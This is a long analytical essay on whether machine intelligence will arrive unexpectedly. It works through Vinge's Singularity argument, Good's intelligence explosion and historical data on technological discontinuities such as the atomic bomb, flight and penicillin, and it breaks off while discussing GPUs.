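# Will Machine Intelligence Arrive Unexpectedly, as a By-product of Technical Progress, or Through a Planned Project?

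## The claim that machine intelligence will arrive unexpectedly

Machine intelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a machine that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Researchers have argued since at least the 1960s about whether anyone can build such a machine and how long it would take. Some expect it to come from a planned project, an organised effort whose stated aim is to build it, while others expect it to be a by-product of work aimed at something else. Separately, they disagree about whether anyone, including the people running the experiment that produces it, will see it coming.

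The best-known case that machine intelligence will arrive unexpectedly is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the technical means to create intelligence greater than their own, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event the Singularity because existing models of human affairs would stop working at that point. He thought it would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", and imagined them saying, "But all our previous models were catatonic! We were just tweaking some parameters...."

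### What researchers adjust

A few terms from present-day AI make the joke easier to judge. A neural network is a program made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products, and passes a simple function of the sum to the next layer. The weights are the network's parameters, and a large modern network has many billions of them. Training finds their values. The computer runs the network on an example, measures the gap between the output and the right answer, calculates which way to move each parameter to narrow the gap, moves each one slightly, and repeats this with the next example. People don't write the final values by hand, and they can't tell what the network can do just by looking through them.

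A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers usually train it first on a huge body of writing and then on examples of useful behaviour, such as answering questions. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, and developers can increase it by using more chips or running them for longer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems to compare them with one another or with people.

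Vinge did not say what kind of program his researchers had, and "tweaking some parameters" in 1993 may have meant no more than changing a few settings. The joke still applies to current practice, except that the training procedure adjusts the parameters, while the researchers choose the size of the network, the data and the compute. Because they find out what they have made by testing it afterwards, they do not know exactly what they have at the end of every training run, though it is harder to say how wrong they could be about it.

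### Good's intelligence explosion

Vinge took the central idea of his argument from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

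Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, put numbers on a simple version of the idea. Suppose that human engineers double the speed of computers every two years. When computers as able as the engineers take over the work, they also need two years for the next doubling. They then think twice as fast, so the following doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or four years, within which the number of doublings has no limit. More generally, if the first doubling takes T years and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, the whole series takes T/(1 − r) years when r is less than one. When r equals one, growth is steady and exponential, and when r is greater than one, progress slows down.

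The economist Robin Hanson objected to the choice of r in one of fifteen posts selected from a September 1998 email debate on Vinge's idea (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He pointed out that the human population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of computer hardware had not shortened to match. He added that no one would expect doubling the number of hardware engineers next year to halve that time. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the calculation as an introduction to positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He thought the real case rested on gains in the quality of thought and on technologies such as nanotechnology and quantum computing.

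Good's argument starts from a machine that already designs machines better than people do, and it concerns the speed of what follows. It gives no reason to think that the first such machine will be unexpected. Good himself pictured something close to the opposite. His paper opens by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which is a call for a project. He held that its designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and he spent much of the paper on a theory of how brains might store and recall meaning. Designers who had developed such a theory would have a fair idea of what they were building.

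### The argument in steps

Vinge scattered his reasoning over several pages and never set it out as premises. Put in order, his argument is roughly as follows.

1. Several routes lead to intelligence greater than human.
2. Computer hardware improves steadily, for commercial reasons that do not depend on anybody wanting machine intelligence.
3. People will find the necessary software by trial and error, so they will find it only after the hardware has become more than ample.
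4. Below some threshold a system looks inert, and a small change can carry it across.
5. Competition ensures that somebody will keep trying.

From these he concludes that the event will probably be unexpected, perhaps even for those who cause it.

Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become "awake", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence that the event will occur, but it has little bearing on whether anyone will foresee it. The routes are also less independent than they appear. In the 1993 text, the first three depend on better hardware. In notes he added in 2003, reprinted in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he granted that the fourth depends on it indirectly, so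 a stall in hardware would delay all four.

Having several routes could still support the case for surprise, because an observer who watches AI laboratories may miss an advance elsewhere. Vinge thought this especially likely for what he called intelligence amplification, meaning tools that make a person with a computer more capable than the person alone. He wrote that most of its developers do not recognise it as such, and in the 1998 debate he added that it "can sneak up on us" out of research that might not seem relevant. But a long series of better tools would not normally produce a sudden event. Vinge agreed that this route might be slow to develop, though he thought it could turn explosive later. Damien Sullivan, another participant, pointed out that companies already make things that no one mind can grasp; he had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. In that sense,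 he argued, superhuman intelligence arrived some time ago through language, money, writing and law, with no particular day on which it could have surprised anybody.

The hardware premise looks the most solid of the five, since Vinge could point to decades of regular improvement. But a forecaster can use that trend to date machine intelligence only if he already knows how much computing a mind requires. In August 1992, participants in a workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, disagreed about how much hardware would match a brain. A minority put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believe, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computers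 double in power every two years, the smaller gap closes around 2012 and the larger in the late 2050s.

Hardware progress also depends on software, as Vinge later saw more clearly. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), a talk on how his own prediction might fail, describes a future in which ever larger software projects collapse, customers stop wanting faster chips that nobody can exploit, and manufacturers relax their schedules. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, then fails even though there is no physical barrier.

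Good imagined designers who would first understand thought and then build a machine that thinks. Vinge instead expected "lots of false starts and experimentation", and inferred that success would come only on hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. Training as developers now practise it fits Vinge's picture better, because a developer can produce an ability without a theory of it. If hardware does get ahead of software in this way, the first program that works may work very well at once, which is one of the ways capability can appear to jump. However, trial and error leads to a leap only if the near misses are useless. If a nearly right program is nearly as good as the right one, there will be visible partial successes first.

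In his 2003 notes, Vinge called software the strongest objection to his prediction, because people might have the raw computing power and never learn to organise it. He offered a half-joking law for that case, under which the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system, E, grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power, H, so that E = k log H for some constant k. If H doubles every T years, then after t years E has grown by k (t/T) log 2. Effectiveness therefore grows linearly while hardware grows exponentially, and each doubling of hardware adds the same amount. Vinge gave effectiveness no unit, so the law is hardly testable as it stands, but it shows how much his conclusion depends on the relation between effectiveness and hardware. If the law held, there would be no abrupt change to surprise anyone.

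Vinge's last premise is that every advance in automation brings such a great economic, military or artistic advantage that a ban would merely hand it to somebody else. "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote, even if every government understood the threat and feared it. This again supports inevitability, but its effect on surprise is mixed. Competition makes rivals keep secrets, which leaves outsiders knowing less than builders. But rivals who know what they are competing for are running planned projects, and they spy on one another and test what they have. Vinge's reliance on competition therefore leaves less room for researchers to reach machine intelligence by accident.

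### The missing threshold

If all of this is true, machine intelligence will arrive, and on hardware with capacity to spare. It would surprise its builders only if their earlier models had been "catatonic". The 1993 essay's only support for that is the imagined outburst.

The idea that a small tweak could take a model from catatonic to superhuman rests on a large assumption. Let x stand for whatever the researchers vary from one model to the next, such as the size of the network, and let A(x) be the resulting ability. If A never rises by more than L for each unit of x, a change of size d raises ability by at most L × d. A small tweak can therefore have this effect only if L is enormous, which means that ability rises almost vertically somewhere on the curve. The builders could also be surprised if ability rose smoothly but their tests registered nothing until it passed a certain level. Better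 tests would remove that surprise. Either explanation could turn out to be true of real systems, but Vinge had no evidence on the point in 1993.

He did have an argument about speed. Because the Singularity involves an intellectual runaway, he reasoned, it will probably occur faster than any earlier technical revolution. The sentence about its being unexpected comes directly afterwards, as if it followed, but a fast event can still be predicted. A controlled demolition, for example, takes seconds, and the crew knows to the minute when it will happen.

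He also drew analogies to the rise of humankind among the animals, the shock wave that forms when a flow passes a critical speed, and an avalanche triggered by something small. Each of these has a threshold, so they illustrate the premise but do not support it. His defenders argued in much the same way. In a 1998 reply to Hanson, Hal Finney suggested that computer simulation would greatly speed up progress once it was powerful enough. He explained why it had not yet done so by saying there was "presumably" a threshold.

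The best way to repair Vinge's argument is to borrow a threshold from Good. A machine that does nine-tenths of the work of designing its successor still needs people to do the last tenth, so even if it works infinitely fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of ten at most. That limit disappears once a machine does all of the work, so the pace of progress could change abruptly after a small gain in ability. But the threshold does not explain how the earlier models could have been catatonic, because a machine that already did nine-tenths of its designers' work would be conspicuously capable.

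### A foreseeable decade and an unforeseeable day

Vinge expected the Singularity to come with warning. He wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030," and in his 2003 notes he still found the range reasonable. He also listed symptoms that people should expect to see beforehand. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, until real technological unemployment arrived. Radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster; he thought the time an idea took to spread through the culture had already shrunk from decades to about eighteen months. Writers and artists would find it harder and harder to imagine anything beyond the present. The idea of the Singularity would become more prominent until everyone took it for granted, but "when it finally happens it may still be a great surprise."

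Vinge held that the decade is foreseeable but the event is not. The two claims are compatible, since earthquakes can also be expected without being predictable, but they rest on different grounds. He derived the time window largely by extrapolating the hardware trend, a method he later disowned. In an April talk to a conference of computer professionals, Vinge (2005) advised his audience not to believe any trend extrapolation, however sophisticated, but to work out several credible scenarios and watch for signs of each. He acknowledged that even this would not cover every possible surprise.

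In a September talk later that year, Vinge (2005) drew the distinction on which the unforeseeable half depends. In his account, a soft takeoff takes years, and people might still dispute exactly when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than a hundred hours and comes "without obvious precursors". His durations varied. In the 2003 notes, a hard takeoff lasts a few hundred hours and a soft one decades, perhaps more than a century. In the April talk, a hard takeoff lasts a few days or hours and a soft one lasts years. The September definition of a hard takeoff also combines brevity and lack of warning, which need not occur together.

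Vinge sketched three ways a hard takeoff could begin: as a side effect of "some random, innocent experiment", as a perhaps unintended marketing coup, or as the chaotic climax of a military arms race. The first is the clearest case of a by-product, since no project is behind it. In the arms race described in the 2003 notes, by contrast, two nation-states pursue superhuman power through separate "manhattan projects", and the equivalent of decades of espionage passes in the final hours. He thought any warning signs of a hard takeoff would be like those of an avalanche or an earthquake, and that the event might well lie beyond rational planning.

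Hanson challenged him on these claims. If faster processors meant faster progress, Hanson argued, the historical record was hard to explain. Growth had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until a century ago, even though human brains ran no faster. Over the past century computers had become vastly faster, but growth had hardly accelerated. Even if total computing power were what counted, he estimated that the economy would double perhaps every two years. That would be extraordinary by any past standard, but it is much slower than a hundred hours, and everyone living through it would notice.

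In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of further technical progress and that progress after it would be harder to understand than any before. Neither claim is about surprise. Hanson gave up, complaining that Vinge held dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast the change would come but was not willing to elaborate on them or defend them. That seems a fair description of the exchange, though Vinge did rank two outcomes in his reply while calling it foolish to bet. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff from a fine-grained distributed system, with many small processors spread through the physical world, rather than from the laboratory of the famous joke. The second most likely was no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software.

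### Planned or by-product, foreseen or unforeseen

Much of the confusion around Vinge's claim comes from treating two questions as one: whether anyone meant to build the machine, and whether anyone expected it when it came. Any combination of answers is possible.

| | Foreseen | Unforeseen |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned project** | The machine that Good wanted built: its designers first work out how thought operates, then construct it | The researchers whom Vinge imagined, with a series of dead models and then a live one |
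| **By-product** | Computers with the raw power of a brain, which chip makers would reach while selling to ordinary customers, on a date that Moravec had estimated | The hard takeoff that Vinge described as a side effect of an innocent experiment |

Vinge's researchers are classed this way because they wanted the success whose timing surprised them, although readers often take them for the model case of an accident. They had built a succession of models and complained that the earlier ones were catatonic, which makes sense only if they had hoped for some sign of life. The foreseen by-product is only an ingredient of machine intelligence, though Vinge based his dates on it. Among older inventions, penicillin would be classed with the innocent experiment, and the atomic bomb, as far as its builders were concerned, with Good's machine.

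The qualification about the bomb's builders matters because an event is foreseen or unforeseen only by particular people. It surprises a group if that group had given it a low probability of happening at that time. Four groups are worth distinguishing.

- The builders run the experiment and see the results first. Vinge claimed least about them: the event would "likely" be unexpected, but only "perhaps" to the researchers involved.
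- The field consists of the other researchers, who know the methods and the published results but not what a rival measured last week.
- Forecasters commit themselves to dates or probabilities in advance, as Good and Vinge did.
- The public, with most of its governments, hears about the work late and at second hand, so almost anything that a closed laboratory does can surprise it.

Each group can also be wrong about whether machine intelligence will come at all, when and how it will come, and how fast things will move once it has begun. Someone who read and believed Vinge's essay in 1993 would not be surprised if the event happened in the 2010s or 2020s, but could still be surprised by how it happened. On Sullivan's view, people would be surprised by none of these things, because the change has no sharp boundary. Forecasters can also be surprised when an event they expect does not happen.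 Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

Whether the date is unexpected also depends on how finely one divides time. Vinge's window, from 2005 to 2030, holds 312 months. If the probability is spread evenly, each month gets about a third of one per cent, so the event would be a surprise in whichever month it came, even to Vinge. In that sense, his claim that the event will be unexpected is nearly empty, because it is true of anything without a scheduled date. A much stronger claim, and the one that would matter to people in the laboratory, is that just before the decisive run, with the previous model's test results in front of them, the builders would give a low probability to what the run is about to produce. Whether that could happen depends on how well one model's behaviour predicts the next's.

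## How earlier technologies arrived

Nobody has built machine intelligence, so the evidence on how it might arrive has to come from earlier technologies. Vinge's essay describes an event that is both sudden and unexpected, and in his innocent experiment the event is also unplanned. Earlier technologies have often had some of these features without the others.

### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, spent several years looking for technologies that had leapt ahead of their own past. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported the results for 37 trends, such as the size of ships and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. (The project's tables count 38.)

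The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* illustrates the calculation with a measure that last stood at 600 and had been rising by two a year. Five years later, a new device takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. In general, if the last record was m₀ in year t₀, the new one is m₁ in year t₁, and the old rate was r a year, the discontinuity is (m₁ − m₀)/r − (t₁ − t₀). For a trend that grows by a constant percentage, the same formula applies to the logarithms. Because the calculation subtracts the elapsed time, a century without progress followed by a sudden jump equal to a century of progress counts as no discontinuity.

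A jump of more than ten years counted as moderate, and one of more than a hundred years as large. A jump also counted as "robust" if a researcher judged that the new point clearly departed from an established trend.

How early a technology seems to have arrived depends largely on the curve that the researchers fitted to the older data. They measured explosives by relative effectiveness, the weight of TNT needed to do the work of one unit of the explosive. This rose from 0.5 in the year 800 to 1.85 in 1942, and the first atomic bombs reached about 4,500. The bomb was some 6,800 years early if chemical explosives had been improving by a constant percentage, about 0.11 per cent a year, and 3.8 million years early if they had been improving by a constant amount. AI Impacts (2015) reported about 7,000 years. The bomb is a huge jump on either curve, but in other cases the choice of curve can decide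 whether there was a large jump. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a hyperbola, which fits the earlier warships better.

### The large jumps

The study found ten large robust discontinuities.

| Event | Date | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Tallest structure | about 8,500 |
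| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military loads across the Atlantic | 351 |
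| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | about 130 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) adds five moderate discontinuities: the warship HMS *Warrior* (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), pellets that a rocket shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa tower (2009). In 48 other cases, a record was at least ten years ahead of the best-guess curve, and often a hundred, but the earlier data were too short, sparse or noisy to make that clearly remarkable. One of these is Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead in pounds of cotton per worker per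 day. Two obscure earlier gins appear to be over a thousand years ahead, probably because records of their predecessors are missing.

None of the ten large jumps was an accident. People set out to lay the cable, cross the ocean, span the river and build the bomb. The altitude reached by the Paris Gun's shells comes closest to a by-product, since the German army's goal was to shell Paris from 75 miles away. In this collection, at least, sudden advances came from deliberate effort, which doesn't fit well with Vinge's innocent experiment.

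Jumps were also much more common in the 16 measures of a product's features, such as the size of a ship, which had 4.6 discontinuities each on average, than in the other 22 measures, which had 0.7. AI Impacts found no large jump in the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to blow things up. Whether an invention was sudden therefore depends on the measure, and a prediction that machine intelligence will arrive suddenly is incomplete unless it names one.

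### Who expected them

Nuclear weapons came from a planned, secret project and were a sudden advance. Their physics also has a real threshold, which Vinge needed for his argument about AI but could not show. A neutron, one of the particles in an atomic nucleus, can split a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons. If two of those split further nuclei, the number of splits doubles at each step, reaching about a thousand after ten steps and a million after twenty, as a colleague of the physicist Leo Szilard explains in an interview on Web of Stories. If, on average, fewer than one does, the reaction dies out. Adding a small amount of material can therefore turn an inert pile into a self-sustaining one.

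Yet the people who crossed the threshold expected it. The physicist Enrico Fermi led the team that built the first such pile, under a stand at the University of Chicago's sports ground. The team counted neutrons as it stacked layers of graphite and uranium, and worked out in advance which layer would make the reaction sustain itself. They knew from theory what to measure while the pile still showed no outward sign of activity.

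The Anglo-American bomb project began late in 1941, according to *Fermi and Szilard*, after a memorandum by two physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, reached their American colleagues. Grace puts the cost of what became known as the Manhattan Project at around $23 billion in 2018 prices, presumably a sharp increase on earlier spending on explosives. She also notes that physicists realized late that a bomb was possible, when it was already worth pursuing on a vast scale. The public learned of the bomb from the news of Hiroshima, but their surprise was a result of secrecy and is not evidence of what the builders expected.

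Progress in superconductors surprised the experts. A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. The first, discovered in 1911, worked at 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and the record then rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year. Physicists thought the accepted theory, dating from 1957, ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducts at around that limit, and in 1987 a related one, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, that does so at 93 kelvin. The gain of 58 kelvin in one year equalled 141 years of progress at the old rate, which put the 1987 material 140 years ahead of the trend. The 1986 material had a greater effect on theory but was only 26 years ahead. Its discovery had given physicists a year's notice that the supposed limit was unreliable.

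The first intercontinental ballistic missile was a great leap in the speed of Atlantic crossings, but it could have been foreseen from the trend in missile range. A ballistic missile's engines fire only at the start, and afterwards it coasts like a thrown stone. On a flat, airless earth, a stone thrown at 45 degrees with speed v lands at a distance R = v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its speed over the ground is v/√2. A missile that can only just cover a distance R must therefore average √(gR/2), or about 7,000 knots for the shortest Atlantic crossing of about 2,600 kilometres. The fastest aircraft to have crossed by 1945 averaged 288 knots, so the first ballistic missile to cross the ocean was bound to beat the record about twenty-fold.

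Grace points out that someone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have predicted this, though that doesn't show anyone did. The transatlantic flight of 1919 followed a similar pattern. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but none could compete for the Atlantic record until one had the range to cross, and by then aircraft were about four times as fast as the best liners.

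### How common jumps are

About 32 per cent of the trends had at least one large robust discontinuity, but AI Impacts had looked for trends that might contain one. It collected about ninety suggestions of technologies, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, and kept those for which it could find data. It calls its results a "loose upper bound" on how often similar trends jump. Even in this sample, a given trend had a large robust discontinuity in only about one year in a thousand.

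In *Added techprior database* (2020), Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had no interest in discontinuities. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. He rated 12 of the discontinuities as big, or 24 per cent of the 50 technologies. He then assumed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four in fifty, rounded up to roughly 10 per cent. For a technology that does have such a discontinuity, he put the chance of it happening in any one year at about 1 per cent. AI Impacts had already measured eight of his technologies and found large discontinuities in three, so his assumption of a third is plausible, though eight cases are very few. For AI he raised the 10 per cent to 30, and said that he had not done so in a principled way.

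Sempere's sample is better than that of AI Impacts, but his measurements are worse because he relied on his own judgement, and he suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. Judgement can, however, catch discontinuities that the AI Impacts method must miss. Sempere rated the Wright brothers a big discontinuity, whereas the AI Impacts series of airspeed records starts with them, in 1903, and a series cannot show a jump at its first point. An invention that is the first of its kind appears as a discontinuity only if a broader measure, such as speed across the Atlantic, already existed. The same problem would affect any attempt to measure the arrival of machine intelligence.

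### First versions are usually poor

Rick Korzekwa's *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) uses the same case studies to describe how big advances usually happen. The first version almost always has little practical value. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, the first aircraft to fly across the Atlantic non-stop crash-landed in Ireland, and the first laser did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. Korzekwa's explanation is that inventors racing for a milestone improve what it requires and sacrifice the rest. Theodore Maiman built the first laser using a design that was easier to get working than those of his rivals, who were trying to build more practical devices.

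Improvement then speeds up. The brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, but after the laser appeared in 1960 it doubled about every six months for more than fifteen years. Computer hardware is a counterexample, because it improved smoothly through several changes in the underlying technology. Korzekwa also found that lesser-known advances usually come shortly before the famous one, and that experts disagree about what will work until someone demonstrates it. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected Maiman's design to succeed. Estimates of the first atomic bomb's yield varied widely, and some Manhattan Project scientists expected the bomb to fail completely.

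The bomb is also the clearest exception to the rule that first versions are poor. Korzekwa thinks that without wartime urgency, secrecy and a severe shortage of uranium and plutonium, physicists would probably have first built a crude test device, useless as a weapon. The conditions that make a first version powerful are thus the conditions of a large, secret, planned project. An invention that follows the usual pattern gives some warning to anyone who sees the poor first version and knows how quickly such things improve.

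Korzekwa did not test these patterns systematically. Most of his examples came to his attention as possible discontinuities, and he gave roughly even odds that at least one of the patterns is mostly wrong. The rule about first versions seems the most likely to hold, because it follows from how people build things.

### Experts who were wrong

Much of the case that insiders are surprised rests on a few stories about eminent people. Yudkowsky uses two of them in an essay on whether anyone will recognise the approach of AGI. One is about Wilbur Wright, who confessed that in 1901 he told his brother Orville "that man would not fly for fifty years", and that he had distrusted himself ever since (Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)*). He said this in a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, so the source is his recollection, seven years later, of a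 remark he made after a discouraging season of glider trials.

The remark shows that someone at the front of a field can be wrong about a date by decades, but not that the flight of December 1903 surprised him. In May 1900 he wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that for some years he had been "afflicted with the belief" that flight was possible. In September 1901, the same year as the remark, he gave the lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901) to a society of engineers in Chicago. He and Orville then tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel, built a better glider and added an engine. By 1903 they had good reason to expect the machine to fly.

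The Wright brothers' work was a planned project, though a tiny one. Even if they had paid themselves wages, they would have spent less than $2,000 over more than three years, according to *They Wouldn't Believe*. Their success surprised other people only much later. By October 1905 the brothers could fly for half an hour, but they then stopped flying and gave no public demonstration until 1908, as American Heritage recounts. When Wilbur prepared to fly in France that year, Ernest Archdeacon of the Aéro-Club stood in the grandstand explaining what was wrong with the design, according to Dayton History Books. Orville later said, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, that scarcely anyone believed in flight until they saw it.

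Archdeacon had also been wrong in the other direction. In a 1908 letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur recalled that two years earlier Archdeacon and two other aviators had predicted that the French would surpass the Wrights within three months. Although Wilbur distrusted his own predictions, he was still confident that an independent solution would take at least five years.

The story about Fermi comes only from Szilard's account in *Reminiscences* (Szilard 1968), which his widow and a colleague edited after his death. Early in 1939, soon after the news that uranium nuclei split, Szilard was worried about a bomb and had the physicist Isidor Rabi pass the concern to Fermi, who replied "Nuts!" When asked to explain, Fermi said there was a remote possibility that splitting uranium releases neutrons, in which case a chain reaction could of course be made. When asked how remote, he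 said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

Fermi's estimate is retold as 90 per cent confidence that a chain reaction was impossible. He doubted that uranium emits neutrons when it splits, which nobody had yet measured. Within weeks, he and Szilard had detected the neutrons in separate experiments. So Fermi was surprised in 1939 by a property of nature, and then spent more than three years building a machine that used it. His surprise is also weak evidence of bad judgement, because events accurately given a ten per cent chance still happen about one time in ten. A long list of insiders' probability estimates, compared with what happened, would be better evidence of whether they can foresee events.

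The third story begins on 11 September 1933, when Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. *The Times* reported the speech the next day. Szilard, then living in London, recalled in the *Reminiscences* that the report annoyed him, and that soon afterwards, while crossing a street, he had the idea of an element that would release two neutrons for each one it absorbed.

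Rutherford was talking about firing particles at atoms, where most of the particles miss and the experimenter puts in more energy than comes out. He was right about that method, but he wrongly applied his conclusion to every method. The one that worked depended on neutrons, which physicists had identified only the year before he spoke. Experts easily make this mistake because they know the existing methods best.

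But Szilard did not foresee the route either. He first looked to beryllium, which did not work, and had no suitable element until the discovery of fission at the end of 1938. Herbert Anderson, a member of Fermi's team, wrote that Szilard had invented the chain reaction eight years before Fermi built one in December 1942. In an interview on the American Institute of Physics website, Szilard credited his awareness of the danger to *The World Set Free*, an H. G. Wells novel about atomic bombs written before the First World War. Wells had imagined the weapon decades ahead, but before 1939 nobody could have predicted when it would arrive.

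All three stories are remembered because the expert was wrong and was soon refuted. Someone who said in 1850 that powered flight was fifty years away would have been nearly right, but that prediction would not have become a famous story. The stories show that a leading researcher can say something is decades away when it is two or three years off, but not how often this happens. In none of them was a builder surprised by the result of his own final experiment.

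### Penicillin

Penicillin is the standard example of an accidental discovery. In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, noticed that a mould had contaminated one of his culture plates and that the bacteria near it were dying. The discovery was a by-product of his research on bacteria.

Penicillin did not become a drug for more than a decade. Korzekwa attributes a ten-year delay largely to scepticism and misunderstanding about penicillin's chemistry and its value as a treatment. Fleming insisted that it was suitable only for surface infections. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain, at Oxford, pursued it as an injection anyway, but their first apparatus did not purify enough to save their first patient. Fleming's observation was an accident, but others developed the medicine deliberately, working from his published account.

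Penicillin's effect on syphilis, one of its main early uses and the measure AI Impacts chose, was not sudden either. Grace reports that American deaths from the disease fell fastest slightly before penicillin could plausibly have been in wide use. An earlier drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", already worked, and penicillin's main advantage seems to have been that it was much less unpleasant to take. The study did not examine other infections, so it does not show that penicillin's effects were gradual overall. Although penicillin was famously discovered by accident, a long period followed in which anyone could have seen what was coming, but few people looked.

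### Aimed and unaimed research

Single cases cannot settle how much of technology comes from planning. In the 1960s two American government agencies tried to count.

The Defense Department's study, Project Hindsight, traced the research behind twenty weapons systems. Its teams identified about 700 "events", each a piece of work that produced important new knowledge or showed that a new engineering idea could be applied. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who reported the results in *Science* in 1967, classed 91 per cent of the events as technology and 9 per cent as science. Nearly all of the science was directed at a defence or commercial need. Undirected science, which researchers pursue with no application in view, accounted for 0.3 per cent of all events, or about two.

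The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's undirected science, commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES), published in 1968, examined five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a technique for studying unstable molecules. Of 341 key events, it classed about 70 per cent as research with no mission in view, 20 per cent as research directed at a mission, and 10 per cent as development and application.

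The main reason for the difference is how far back each study looked. Hindsight went back about twenty years, while TRACES went back fifty or more. TRACES found that undirected work was most frequent between twenty and thirty years before the innovation, and that about nine-tenths of it was complete ten years before. Most of the evidence for undirected science therefore lay outside the period Hindsight covered. Sherwin and Isenson themselves granted that such science had been immensely valuable over fifty years or more. The choice of cases also mattered, because a weapons system is largely an assembly of engineering improvements. Each agency also had an interest in the answer it got.

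Both results can be true of the same invention. An account of the atomic bomb that starts in 1941 consists almost entirely of directed work. One that starts a decade earlier also includes James Chadwick's identification of the neutron and the work of Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin who were not looking for a source of energy or a weapon. They were sorting the radioactive products of uranium when they found barium, the first sign that the nucleus had split.

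## Abilities that come as by-products of training for something else

How planned a language model looks depends, as with the atomic bomb, on how far back one traces its history. Companies train these models deliberately and at great expense, but the hardware, the network design and the text all came from other people's work. The finished models also have abilities that nobody trained them for. These two facts are the best evidence that machine intelligence itself could be a by-product, so it matters exactly what people were aiming at in each case.

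### Borrowed ingredients

Chip manufacturers developed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw the images in video games. To draw a frame, a GPU does the same simple arithmetic on many points at once. Training a neural network takes mostly the same kind of arithmetic, and most of it can also happen at once. Companies competing for gamers therefore ended up with good hardware for neural networks. This is the kind of commercially driven hardware progress that Vinge relied on.

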